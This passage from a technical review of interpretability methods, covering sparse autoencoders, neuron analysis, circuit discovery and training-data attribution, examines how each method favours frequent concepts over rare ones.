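BeFOND had a larger lead on a test of changing one attribute of something in the model without disturbing the others. It scored 0.827, against 0.748 for the BatchTopK SAE trained on the same amount of data and 0.756 for Gemma Scope.

Neither test provides much evidence about rare concepts. A concept with a base rate of one in a million would appear about six times in six million tokens, and a one-in-a-billion concept would probably not appear. Classification scores can also level off while the dictionary is still changing. Ghosh and colleagues matched the features of a BatchTopK SAE to those of one trained on 500 million tokens. Only 2% had a close match after five million tokens, and 29% did after 50 million.

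BeFOND took 12 to 14 times as long per token to train as BatchTopK across dictionary sizes. On eight high-end GPUs, training the largest dictionary on a million tokens took about 16 minutes with BeFOND and 70 seconds with BatchTopK. BeFOND's training time is manageable if a few million tokens are enough, but finding very rare concepts would require much more text.

### Moving common tokens out of the dictionary

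Dooms and Wilhelm, who found short token sequences that were over a million times more likely than their baseline, proposed keeping the most predictable part of the activations away from the dictionary. Their tokenized SAE adds a vector v for the current token to the reconstruction:

x ≈ b + v(token) + f₁(x)·d₁ + f₂(x)·d₂ + f₃(x)·d₃ + …

In a tokenized SAE, each token's vector starts out as the activations the model produces when that token is the only text it has seen, and training then adjusts it. The features then only have to account for what the rest of the text contributes. In one public SAE for GPT-2 small, many features mainly reconstructed common single tokens, and almost 70% reconstructed common pairs. In the tokenized SAEs, fewer than 5% of the features responded to any single token.

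The tokenized SAEs for GPT-2 small needed about 25% fewer active features for the same reconstruction quality and reached the final performance of ordinary SAEs six to ten times faster. In Pythia 1.4B, a larger model, replacing the activations at one middle layer with an SAE's reconstruction raised the model's loss by 7.6% with an ordinary SAE and by 4.5% with a tokenized one. The researchers had trained the Pythia SAEs on only 70 million tokens, though, and did not consider them fully trained.

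These savings depend partly on whether the lookup table is counted. GPT-2's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens and the dictionaries had 12,288 features, so the table contains about four times as many vectors as the dictionary. Each token uses one of the table's vectors, which isn't counted as an active feature.

The features also seemed more interesting. In a blind comparison, Dooms and Wilhelm rated 20 features from each of several SAEs on a scale from 1 for single tokens to 5 for deep meanings. With a lookup table, the average rose from 1.7 to 3.0 for one SAE design and from 1.1 to 2.9 for another. The public SAE, which has no lookup table, scored 2.5. They note that 20 features per SAE are too few for firm conclusions.

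The researchers also did not test whether the freed features went to rare concepts, and a rough calculation suggests a modest effect. If a lookup table freed the 35% to 45% of features that mainly reconstruct common single tokens, the number available for everything else would grow by a factor of 1.5 to 1.8. By the threshold from Claude 3 Sonnet, the rarest concepts in the dictionary would then be less than twice as rare as before. The table does not cover common phrases of two or more tokens, although the researchers suggest extending it to them.

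### Choosing a remedy

The four changes differ in what they require and in whether they help a dictionary that is too small for everything the model represents:

| Change | Needs examples in advance? | Main cost | Helps a dictionary that is too small? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieved text | Yes | A separate dictionary for each subject | Yes, within that subject |
| Tilted loss | No | More weight on noise, less stable training | Possibly, if missing concepts cause large errors |
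| Fisher preconditioning | No | 12 to 14 times the training time per token in BeFOND | Not directly |
| Token lookup | No | One extra vector per token in the vocabulary | A little |

Someone with examples of a specific concept could train a probe instead, which may need only a handful of positive examples. Retrieval is more useful to someone who knows the subject but not the concepts within it, because the SAE may learn features for concepts that nobody thought to label. The seed still determines which text is retrieved for training, and Muhamed and colleagues acknowledge that an unrepresentative seed can cause the SAE to miss relevant concepts.

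The methods that need no examples at training time only postpone the problem. Even if they produce a feature for a rare concept, someone has to find it among hundreds of thousands of others and recognize what it represents, possibly from only a few activating examples.

The changes could also work together, since they act on different parts of training. Muhamed and colleagues already combine retrieval with tilting. A natural next experiment would be to add a token lookup table to a specialized SAE, because retrieved text also contains common words.

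### Reading the model's own neurons

A more radical answer is to do without a dictionary. Researchers turned to SAEs largely because single neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. In October 2026, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, by Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, argued that this impression was mostly wrong. Cammarata counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately because they can have different roles. In Qwen3-32B, an open language model, an estimated 90% of these halves have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and the remaining 2% to 4% are not yet understood. Cammarata calls the audits behind these figures preliminary and notes that the results depend on what counts as one job and how weak an activation can be and still be included.

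In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Anthropic, 2026), Shone and Dunlap reached a similar conclusion by looking at what neurons add to the output as well as what makes them fire. They found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of sampled cases. The model usually spreads a fact over many neurons, but those neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact.

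If neurons are this readable, one source of frequency bias disappears, because there is no second network to train. An SAE's training loss and training data no longer affect which concepts get a feature. The model's own training data still has an effect, and it is still difficult to work out what each neuron does.

One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B adds the name "John" when the text is about either the password-cracking program John the Ripper or the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description of what activates this neuron does not mention "John". *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) describes a neuron for Colorado that has a rare second role involving tornadoes. Someone who read only the neuron's most typical examples could easily miss the tornado role.

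A rare concept may also lack a neuron of its own. Cammarata found that smaller image networks have neurons for broad categories, such as one neuron for many kinds of car, while larger ones have separate neurons for specific kinds. In language models, a neuron's weaker activations tend to cover related things, as when a neuron for the *Titanic* responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. A rare concept could therefore appear only among the weak activations of a neuron for something more common, where it would be hard to notice.

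The evidence that weak activations can be ignored is an average, so it could miss large effects on rare tokens. Tigges and colleagues switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in an open Qwen model at each step, and the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. But if switching them off doubled the loss on one token in a thousand, that would add only about 0.1% to the average. The researchers' descriptions of neurons were also 95% accurate at predicting whether a neuron would fire on a passage, when the alternative was random text. If a neuron fires on one passage in a thousand, and its description is wrong 5% of the time both when it fires and when it doesn't, only about 2% of the predicted firings would be right.

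Reading neurons may also take more work as models grow. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models must keep active on each token to limit the rise in loss to the same 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons kept active fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number per token rose about twentyfold. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) argued that the choice of text still matters, because interpretability is supposed to reveal unexpected behavior in situations researchers have not yet studied.

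Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, tested neurons as detectors of harmful text. They chose neurons by looking at top-activating passages, automated descriptions and the words that each neuron promotes. These neurons usually did better than keyword search but worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Using them requires no training, but someone still has to decide to look for harmful text, and choosing them by top-activating passages reintroduces the frequency bias of the data those passages come from.

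For some purposes, researchers can choose neurons without using any text. Shone and Dunlap also compared the neurons of finetuned models with those of the original models and developed ways to find hidden behaviors from the weights alone. A change in the weights can be large even if the behavior it produces is rare, so this comparison does not depend on how often the behavior appears in a sample of text. It requires access to the original model and can reveal only what finetuning changed.

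## Do token attributions and circuits describe only the common case?

Token attributions and circuits can describe rare cases, but some routine choices in how researchers compute them favor common ones. An attribution computed on a single prompt does not depend directly on how often anything occurs elsewhere. Frequency can affect the results through the baseline that researchers compare a component with, and through averaging scores over many prompts. Averaging can hide a mechanism that handles a small minority of prompts, but the most relevant experiments don't test shares below 10%, so there is little evidence about rarer mechanisms.

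### Gradient times activation

A widely used attribution multiplies two numbers:

attribution = activation × gradient

For an SAE feature, the activation is how strongly the feature fires, and the gradient is how much the output changes per unit of extra firing. The output is usually the difference between the model's scores for two possible next words, such as "sad" and "happy". Suppose a feature fires at strength 4, and each extra unit raises the score for "sad" relative to "happy" by 0.5. Its attribution is 4 × 0.5 = 2. A feature that fires at strength 20 but has a gradient of only 0.01 has an attribution of 20 × 0.01 = 0.2. For an input token, researchers multiply each number in the token's vector by its gradient and add up the results.

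The product estimates the effect of switching the feature off, assuming that the gradient stays the same as the activation falls to zero, which it often doesn't. If a feature's effect levels off at high activations, the gradient there is close to zero, even though removing the feature would change the output a lot. Integrated gradients, a common refinement, averages the gradient over several points between a baseline and the actual value. Ablation, a slower alternative, switches off each feature in turn and reruns the model. Templeton and colleagues did this for every active feature in their examples from Claude 3 Sonnet, and the results had a correlation of 0.8 with attribution.

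### Features that fire strongly and features that matter

For the prompt about John wanting to be alone, attribution ranked the sadness feature above the features for "be" and "alone" because of the gradient. The "be" and "alone" features fired more strongly but did less to make the model prefer "sad" to "happy".

The difference was larger on a prompt that requires several steps: *Fact: The capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball is*. The features with the largest effect on the answer, "Sacramento", included ones for Kobe Bryant, California, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers. The Lakers feature ranked 70th by activation and the California feature 97th. Three of the ten most active features were among the ten with the largest ablation effects, compared with eight of the ten features with the highest attributions.

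These examples show that attribution can reduce a bias toward surface wording, but not how often it does. Templeton and colleagues call the Kobe Bryant example "somewhat cherry-picked". On some other prompts, attribution mostly found features for the input words or the output, with no interesting steps in between.

The comparison word also affects which features turn up. Attribution for "Sacramento" relative to "Albany" cancels out anything that raises both equally, such as a feature that promotes city names in general. With other comparison words, the team sometimes got features broadly related to trivia questions or geography.

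Somewhat broader evidence suggests that activation is a poor guide to importance. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) switched off each active feature on 20 prompts and measured the change in the model's output. A feature's total influence through all the paths they traced predicted this change best, followed by its direct effect on the output, and its activation predicted it worst.

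Neither team tested whether attributions favor common words. Doing so would require comparing words that matter equally to the output but differ in frequency. A high score for a common word is not necessarily a sign of bias, because some common words, such as "not", often determine the answer.

### Comparing with zero or with the average

Attribution and ablation both need a baseline, the value that a component would have if it were "removed". In general:

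attribution = (activation − baseline) × gradient

Templeton and colleagues used a baseline of zero. Other researchers replace a component's activation with its average over a set of prompts (mean ablation) or with its value on a different prompt (resample ablation).

Take two components that each raise the output by one unit per unit of activation. One always has an activation of 10, and the other has an activation of 10 on 1% of prompts and zero on the rest, so its average is 0.1. Their attributions are:

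| Component | Zero baseline, ordinary prompt | Zero baseline, rare prompt | Average baseline, ordinary prompt | Average baseline, rare prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always on | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| On in 1% of prompts | 0 | 10 | −0.1 | 9.9 |

With a zero baseline, a component that is always on receives attribution for its usual activity. An average baseline subtracts that activity and measures only how far each component departs from its average, so a rarely active component stands out when a rare prompt activates it.

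Averaging the scores over all prompts undoes this advantage. With the zero baseline, the common component averages 10 and the rare one 0.1. With the average baseline, the rare component's positive and negative scores cancel exactly, and both components average zero. If the signs are ignored, the rare component averages about 0.2, only a fiftieth of its score on the prompts where it is active. Researchers often compute the baseline on a separate set of prompts, so the cancellation is less exact.

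Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) showed in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* that the choice of baseline can change which circuit is correct. They used a tiny model whose algorithm they knew. At each position in a text, it outputs the share of characters so far that are "x". One of its connections carries only information about position, which is the same for every input. The circuit doesn't need this connection if it is replaced with its value from another input, since nothing changes, but does need it if it is replaced with zero, which destroys the information. Three automated methods had seemed to make mistakes on this model, but they recovered the circuit perfectly once the reference answer used the same kind of ablation as they did.

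The right baseline depends on the purpose. Miller and colleagues discuss a well-known circuit in GPT-2 small that completes sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for" with "Mary". They recommend zero ablation if the circuit should include the mechanism that makes the model output a name at all, and mean ablation if it should explain only which name the model outputs.

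Ameisen and colleagues make a similar choice by hand. Their simplified diagrams often leave out features that are necessary but uninteresting, such as one that recognizes a math problem. They suggest that a more principled method might exclude features present on every prompt of a given kind. This would resemble inverse document frequency, which gives less weight to words that appear in many documents.

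### How a circuit can miss 5% of prompts

To find a circuit for a whole task, researchers typically collect several hundred prompts and pair each with a corrupted version that changes the answer. They score each connection in the model by how much the output changes when they replace that connection's value with its value from the corrupted prompt, or they estimate this change with gradients. They then average the scores over all prompts and keep the connections with the largest averages.

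The usual test of the result is its faithfulness. Researchers replace everything outside the circuit and measure how much of the model's behavior survives:

faithfulness = (circuit's score − empty circuit's score) ÷ (full model's score − empty circuit's score)

The score is often the model's preference for the correct answer over a wrong one, averaged over the test prompts. A faithfulness of 1, or 100%, means the circuit matches the full model.

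Suppose that one route through the model handles 95% of prompts and a separate route handles the other 5%. A circuit that contains only the common route could work perfectly on 95% of prompts and fail completely on the rest:

average faithfulness = 0.95 × 100% + 0.05 × 0% = 95%

The circuit would pass a test that requires 90% faithfulness. If the model's preference for the correct answer were half as strong on the minority prompts, the circuit would score 97%, because dividing the average scores gives 0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.025). Faithfulness can also exceed 100% on some prompts and offset failures on others. A circuit that scored 106% on 85% of prompts and zero on the other 15% would still pass.

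The average also affects which connections the circuit contains. If a connection on the common route and one on the rare route have equally large effects when used, the common one gets an average score 19 times as high. Whether the circuit includes the rare connection then depends on how many connections the researchers keep.

Reporting scores for individual prompts would reveal such a failure, but they need careful interpretation. Miller and colleagues found that the GPT-2 circuit for names was faithful on average but not on many single prompts, with some scores in the tens of thousands of percent. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) argue that the extreme scores mostly come from how faithfulness is defined. If the full model's preference changes by 0.01 on a prompt and the circuit's changes by 1, the circuit's faithfulness is 10,000%, although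 the absolute difference is small. A low score on prompts where the full model has a strong preference would be better evidence of a missing mechanism.

A test can also miss rare behavior by looking only at likely outputs. In *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs*, Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues (2026) found that a small part of a model, mostly in its early layers, can reconstruct the most likely next tokens in the output distribution. A circuit judged only on those tokens could leave out the parts of the model that produce unlikely ones.

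### Mixing two tasks on purpose

Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, came closest to testing the 95/5 example. They mixed prompts from two tasks that a model handles differently, looked for a single circuit, and tested it on each task separately. One pair consisted of addition problems and questions about which object is in which box. With Llama 3.1 8B, the faithfulness scores were:

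| Prompts used to find the circuit | Addition | Boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Boxes only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The mixed circuit worked on both tasks, and 98% of its connections also appeared in at least one of the separate circuits. Someone who saw only its scores could easily conclude that the model uses one mechanism for both tasks. Here averaging merged two mechanisms, which makes the model hard to understand in a different way than losing one would.

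Rai and colleagues also varied the proportions of the two tasks in steps of 10 percentage points. In Llama, each task generally scored about as well as it did with its own circuit, as long as both tasks were present. But in GPT-2 small, when the name task made up 30% of the prompts and a sequence-copying task made up the rest, the name task reached 88% of the score it got from its own circuit. It matched that score only when its share rose to 40%.

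A cruder way of estimating the scores could miss a task even when the tasks had equal shares of the prompts. With that estimate, the circuit for addition and boxes in Llama scored 0.71 on addition but only 0.08 on boxes, compared with 0.49 for a circuit found on boxes alone. Whether a mechanism is still found after averaging therefore depends on more than its share of the prompts.

The circuits were also large, which probably helped the minority task. They contained 5% of the model's connections, roughly 50,000 in Llama, so they could include many with low average scores. Rai and colleagues tested no minority share below 10%, and they caution that circuits may only partly recover mechanisms used by a small subset of prompts. Much rarer mechanisms may not appear in the prompts at all. If a mechanism handles one prompt in a thousand, a random set of 600, the number they used, has only a 45%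 chance of containing at least one example.

### Different wordings of one task

The same problem can arise within what people regard as a single task. Rai and colleagues compared 136 pairs of variants, such as active and passive sentences or prompts with two and three names. In 43 pairs, the circuit for each variant also worked on the other. In 86 pairs, only one of the two circuits worked on the other variant, and in seven pairs neither did. For example, a circuit that Qwen 2.5 7B used to recall the first object in a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on that task but 0.27 when the question was about the eighth object.

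Wu, Tonin and Cevher found a circuit for each of 1,000 prompts that test whether GPT-2 small makes verbs agree with their subjects. The sentence templates fell into two groups whose circuits shared almost no connections. The researchers conclude that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable, since people can phrase a task in countless ways.

However, circuits with different connections may still implement the same mechanism. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) reports 330 circuits found under varying settings for one GPT-2 small task. Of the model's 32,491 connections, 464 appeared in at least one circuit, but only seven appeared in more than 80% of them. A connection that appears in a few circuits could belong to a rare mechanism or be an accident of the search. Testing each circuit on the other's prompts, as Rai and colleagues did, gives better evidence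 than counting shared connections.

Rai and colleagues propose grouping prompts by their attribution patterns before averaging, then finding a circuit for each group. The grouping completely separated prompts from different tasks. It also largely separated the variants in the seven pairs where neither variant's circuit worked on the other. For the remaining pairs, the resulting circuits were not consistently more distinct than circuits from random groups.

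The grouping may itself favor common patterns. Principal component analysis first compresses each prompt's attributions to 20 dimensions, so a mechanism used by very few prompts could disappear before the prompts are grouped.

### Do rare words need their own circuits?

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, the most direct test of word frequency in circuits, found little sign of a separate mechanism for rare words. It studied a task in which a model sees a sequence such as A B C D, later sees A B C again, and has to predict D. The tokens came from four frequency bands, plus a control group sampled by natural frequency, and the study extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models. The extraction method tries removing each connection in turn and keeps the connection if removing it would change the output enough.

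Circuits for rare tokens were consistently larger, but this may not mean that the models process rare tokens differently. Connections found in only one band also improved performance in the others. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most bands achieved at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Swapping internal activations between bands also didn't disrupt the task. A smaller experiment on subject-verb agreement gave similar results.

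These null results are more convincing because the same tests distinguished circuits known to differ. The researchers trained small models to follow two different rules depending on a cue, and confirmed that the rules relied on different components.

A copying circuit found on common words seems to describe how the model copies rare words too, which makes sense because copying works the same way whatever the token is. This result is weaker evidence about rare situations that call for a different computation, such as recognizing an unusual kind of request. The tests also compared connections between whole components, so they could have missed differences between individual features or token positions.

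The same experiments showed that a lenient test can make an incomplete circuit look complete. When testing a circuit, many researchers keep all the outgoing connections of its components, including those that the search discarded. This raised apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected connections. A minority route missing from the circuit could still operate through the extra connections.

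### Error nodes

Ameisen and colleagues draw a separate attribution graph for each prompt, which avoids averaging over prompts. They use a cross-layer transcoder, which is a dictionary like an SAE except that it reproduces what certain parts of the model compute rather than the activations at one point. The graph's nodes include input tokens, active features and possible outputs. The strength of a connection is the source feature's activation multiplied by a weight that measures how much that feature affects the target.

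The dictionary never reproduces the model exactly, so the researchers add error nodes, which contain whatever part of the computation the features missed. An error node can affect other nodes, but it has no inputs and no interpretable meaning. Ameisen and colleagues attribute the errors partly to dictionaries being too small to have a feature for every concept the model represents. Since small dictionaries tend to leave out rare concepts, some of their contribution should end up in error nodes.

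Error nodes can account for much of a graph. In one graph that the team presents as representative, error nodes supplied about 20% of the inputs to other nodes, weighted by the importance of the receiving nodes. Features and input tokens supplied the rest. In another case, Claude 3.5 Haiku refused a malware request that used scrambled spelling and capitalization. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace what had led to the refusal.

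An error node is still better than an invisible omission, because it shows that something is missing and how much that matters to the answer. However, its size does not show whether it contains a rare concept, a poorly reconstructed common one or noise. An SAE specialized in the relevant subject might turn some of the error into features, but Ameisen and colleagues did not measure how much of the error comes from rare concepts.

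Frequency returns when researchers try to combine the graphs into a general map of how features interact. The dictionary gives a fixed weight V between any two features, but many large weights connect features that never fire together and so have no effect. To filter these out, Ameisen and colleagues multiply each weight by a measure of how often the features are active together. With s for the source feature's activation and t for the target's:

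adjusted weight = V × average(s × t) ÷ average(t)

Dividing by the target's average activation corrects for rare targets but not for rare causes. Suppose one feature is active in half of the cases where a refusal feature fires, and another is active in one in a thousand. If they have the same weight V and fire equally strongly, the common cause gets an adjusted weight 500 times as large, although both contribute equally when present. The formula also misses features that matter because they stop another feature from firing, since the two are rarely active together.

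Rare connections are hard to distinguish from meaningless ones in any sample. Even among the largest positive weights, many connected features that never fired together in about 150 million tokens. Ameisen and colleagues think this suggests that the weights are meaningless, but acknowledge that the sample may have missed the tokens where they matter. A connection used once in a billion tokens would have about an 86% chance of not appearing in a sample that size. A graph of a prompt that uses the connection could reveal it, but someone would first have to find such a prompt.

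## Which documents does training-data attribution favour?

Training-data attribution scores how much a training document contributed to an output. It favors documents with large gradients, which are often long and irrelevant, unless researchers correct for gradient size. After the correction, the top-ranked documents tend to affect the model's answer, but many don't state the relevant fact, and some only share the query's format or wording. Frequency explains part of this, and documents that state common facts can rank lower because of it.

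### The product of two gradients

Suppose that a model completes "Marie Curie was born in" with "Warsaw", and someone wants to know which documents are responsible. The most direct test is to remove a document, retrain the model and see how the answer changes, but this is far too expensive to repeat for millions of documents. Influence functions estimate the result from a single trained model. Koh and Liang adapted them to deep learning in 2017 from statistical work of the 1970s. For a document d and a query q:

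influence(d, q) = ∇L(q) · H⁻¹∇L(d)

Here L is the model's loss and ∇L is its gradient with respect to the parameters. Muhamed and colleagues used the same kind of product, without H, to choose text for their specialized SAEs. A document scores high if a training step on it would also lower the loss on the query.

The matrix H, called the Hessian, measures how sharply the average training loss curves in each direction. In a model with one parameter, H is a single number, and doubling it halves how far one document can shift the parameter's best value. A document therefore has little influence along directions where the loss on the rest of the data curves sharply. Researchers usually approximate H by averaging products of gradients over many documents, so its inverse reduces the weight of gradient directions that many documents share, much as inverse document frequency reduces the weight of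 words that appear in many documents.

An exact Hessian for a language model would have billions of rows. Popular methods such as TRAK, EK-FAC and TrackStar approximate it in different ways, while TracIn leaves it out and adds up the products from several points in training. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) points out that the formula also assumes training has reached a minimum of the loss, which rarely happens in neural networks.

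### Why one document can rank high for every query

Leaving H aside, the product depends on the lengths of the two gradients and on the angle between them:

∇L(q) · ∇L(d) = length of ∇L(q) × length of ∇L(d) × cosine of the angle

For a given query, the length of the query's gradient is the same for every document, so the ranking depends on the length of the document's gradient and the cosine between the two gradients. A document with a gradient of length 100 and a cosine of 0.05 scores 5 times the length of the query's gradient. A far more relevant document with a gradient of length 5 and a cosine of 0.6 scores only 3 times that length. The document with the longer gradient will also rank high for any other query it is even slightly aligned with.

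*Attribution-Based Compensation Is Incentive-Incompatible for LLMs* (2026), citing earlier work, notes that this problem is especially severe in language models because a document's gradient is the sum of its tokens' gradients. The sum of 1,000 token gradients of length 1 has a length of about 32 if their directions are unrelated, and 1,000 if they all point the same way.

The usual remedy, unit normalization, divides each gradient by its norm, so the score depends only on the cosine between gradients. BM25's length correction addresses a similar problem in search engines, where long documents match more queries by chance because they contain more words. At a common setting, a word must appear 7.75 times in a document ten times the average length to add as much to the score as one appearance does in a document of average length.

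BM25 corrects for the number of words in a document, whereas unit normalization corrects for the length of its gradient, which can be long even for a short text if the model predicts it badly. Some documents also have long gradients because they changed the model a lot, and unit normalization removes that information.

### BM25 as a rival to gradients

Gradient-based methods performed poorly in the first large test of whether training-data attribution can find the source of a fact. In *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data*, Akyürek, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned mT5, a multilingual model from Google, to fill in missing names in Wikipedia sentences, then checked how highly each method ranked sentences that stated a given fact. Their main measure was mean reciprocal rank (MRR), which is one divided by the rank of the first correct sentence,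 averaged over all queries, so a perfect score is 1.

BM25 scored 0.78 without using the model. TracIn scored at most 0.62, and removing unit normalization lowered that by 0.33. The comparison even favored TracIn, because it only had to rank a few hundred candidates that included every correct sentence.

BM25 gives a higher score to sentences that share rare words with the query, and a query and a sentence about the same person usually share a rare name. When Akyürek and colleagues invented entities and varied how their names were written, so that "entity-4" might appear elsewhere as "IV-entity", TracIn scored 1.00 and BM25 scored 0.88. Using invented facts also removed TracIn's other disadvantage, saturation. If mT5 had already learned a fact before fine-tuning, its loss on that fact was close to zero, which left almost no gradient to trace.

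A passage can mention the same name as a fact without supporting that fact. In *FASTTRACK*, Chen, Kang and colleagues (2024) found that BM25 also retrieves passages that use the query's words but contradict it. On a pool of 10,000 Wikipedia examples, BM25 still had an F1 score of 0.40, compared with 0.02 for TracIn.

### Stating a fact and changing the answer

A document can state a fact without affecting a model's answer. In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) measured separately whether documents stated a fact and whether they affected the answer. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on C4, a public collection of web text, and searched all of the collection's 365 million passages for the sources of about 5,400 facts.

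An automated check determined whether each retrieved passage stated the fact. To measure influence, the team trained the finished model for one more step on a retrieved passage and recorded the change in the probability of the correct answer. They averaged the change over the top ten passages for each fact.

| Method | MRR | Facts with a supporting passage in the top ten | Change in the answer's probability |
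|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.687 | 84.5% | +0.83% |
| Gradient product | 0.003 | 1.5% | +0.04% |
| Gradient product, unit-normalized | 0.252 | 39.3% | +1.95% |
| TrackStar | 0.338 | 51.5% | +2.11% |

Without unit normalization, the search often returned long, irrelevant passages. TrackStar, the team's own method, adds a curvature correction to the normalized product. The passages TrackStar retrieved raised the probability of the answer about 2.5 times as much as BM25's did, although BM25 was much better at finding passages that stated the fact.

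The test of influence somewhat favors gradient methods, because they estimate something close to the effect of one training step. By that reasoning, the raw product should have done well, but it had almost no effect. Chang and colleagues find this surprising and conclude that the corrections mainly remove noise. The test also comes after training, so a passage from which the model learned a fact early on may no longer have much effect.

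Some influential passages seem to help the model guess. When asked where Alemayehu Shumye died, the model correctly answered Addis Ababa. TrackStar's top passage was about a different Alemayehu, a professor in California, and could have helped the model associate the name with Ethiopia. Other passages repeat an answer many times. When asked about the language of "Présent", the model wrongly answered English, and one of the top passages consisted of the notice "Sorry, this entry is only available in English" and variations on it. Unit normalization doesn't exclude such a passage, because repetition makes its gradient point more consistently in one direction.

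The kinds of passages TrackStar retrieved varied with how often a fact's two entities appeared together in C4. For facts whose entities appeared together in 100 to 1,000 passages, nearly 40% of the top results stated the fact. Partial matches, such as a shared first name, were more common for rarer facts. The share of results that stated the fact also fell for the most common facts, with at least 10,000 co-occurrences. Chang and colleagues suggest that the model learned these facts early, so their gradients were small by the end of training, though errors in the data also contributed.

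### Matching the format of the answer

Chang and colleagues also kept finding passages that mostly mimicked the question's template. To reduce this, TrackStar estimates its curvature correction largely from the queries, which gives less weight to gradient directions the queries share. In a separate test on 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences, this raised the MRR from 0.295 to 0.365.

Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods*, measured how answer format affects gradients. They rewrote questions from five benchmarks so that the answers took different forms, such as true or false, a letter, or structured data, and compared the gradients of the resulting examples in eight models. After they adjusted for noise, gradients from different benchmarks with the same answer format had a cosine similarity near 0.4, while gradients from the same benchmark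 in different kinds of format had a cosine similarity near zero.

Gradient length can't explain this result, because Kim and colleagues used cosine similarity, which ignores length. They did not correct for curvature, and doing so might have removed some of the shared format. The same tendency appears in data selected with gradients. LESS, a method for choosing fine-tuning examples, picked examples with letter answers at 3.7 times their share of the pool when the target was a multiple-choice benchmark.

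### Facts that exist nowhere else

Training-data attribution methods are hard to judge on real facts, because a model may have learned the same fact from several places. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) introduced a benchmark called CATT that uses invented facts. In its main task, each fact is that a made-up function always returns a particular made-up token. The researchers had a language model write 1 to 50 documents about each of 50 functions, in genres ranging from tutorials to test files. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, on these documents and then queried it in wording that none of the documents used.

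They also made versions of the data with decoys, one-line texts that copied the wording of the query and gave the correct answer, but for a different function. The table shows recall, the share of a function's N documents that appear among the N highest-ranked:

| Method | 1 document per fact | 10 documents | 50 documents | 50 documents, with decoys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.89 |
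| EK-FAC | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.45 | 0.18 |
| TRAK | 0.88 | 0.24 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| TRAK, less compressed | 0.97 | 0.84 | 0.51 | 0.00 |
| Gradient product | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.01 |

Both repetition and the number of times each model trained on each document change across the table. Each model trained for about the same number of steps before decoys were added, so it trained on each document 200 times when there was one per fact and four times when there were 50. Compression also causes much of TRAK's decline. The standard version reduces each gradient to 4,000 numbers, and recall fell much less when Yu and colleagues kept about 127,000.

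A low score for a document that states a repeated fact can also be correct. Influence functions estimate how much the model's answer would change if one document were removed, and if 50 documents state the same fact, removing one would hardly change the answer. Sindlinger and colleagues cite this failure to account for groups of documents as a weakness of the whole approach. The true scores are small and easily lost in noise, which makes it hard to find all 50 documents.

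### A few tokens in a long document

Yu and colleagues trace many of the failures to how methods combine token scores. Only a few tokens in a document express the fact, but the document's score is an average over all of them. For example, if ten tokens in a 240-token document each score 1 and the rest score zero, the average is 0.04. A 12-token decoy with only one token that scores 1 averages 0.08 and ranks higher. Averaging therefore favours short documents, while summing the scores without normalizing favours long ones.

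The loss function makes this worse by muting the tokens that a model has learned best. Language models train on cross-entropy, which is −log p for a token to which the model gives probability p. An alternative is the negative log-odds, −log(p ÷ (1 − p)). Their gradients are:

∇(−log p) = −∇p ÷ p

∇(−log(p ÷ (1 − p))) = −∇p ÷ (p(1 − p))

Dividing the first by the second leaves a factor of 1 − p:

cross-entropy gradient = (1 − p) × log-odds gradient

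The two gradients point in the same direction, but cross-entropy shrinks the gradient of any token the model predicts confidently. It multiplies the gradient by 0.5 for a token with a probability of 50% and by 0.01 for one with a probability of 99%. A model that has learned a function well will confidently predict the function's output, so the token that states this output may contribute very little to the document's score.

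TRAK uses log-odds but then multiplies each document's score by one minus its average token probability. In the CATT data, this factor was about 0.17 to 0.20 for decoys and less than 0.01 for the documents that stated the facts. As a result, a decoy ranked first for every query.

Yu and colleagues replaced cross-entropy with log-odds and averaged only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document. With decoys and 50 documents per fact, the simple gradient product's recall on one model rose from 0.01 to 0.30 with the top tokens alone, to 0.35 with log-odds alone, and to 1.00 with both. Across all the tasks, both changes together raised average recall by 35 percentage points for TrackStar and 72 for the gradient product. The gains for four other methods fell between these.

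The changes did not help everywhere. Standard TRAK has no scores for individual tokens, and dropping its extra factor left its recall at 0.07 with 50 documents per fact and no decoys. TrackStar still averaged only 0.13 with decoys. In a second task, where the model learned rules for sorting objects into queues, EK-FAC reached 0.55 on average and BM25 scored 1.00. Both tasks were unusually easy for BM25 because each function had a unique name and each rule had its own vocabulary.

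### What happens after removing the documents

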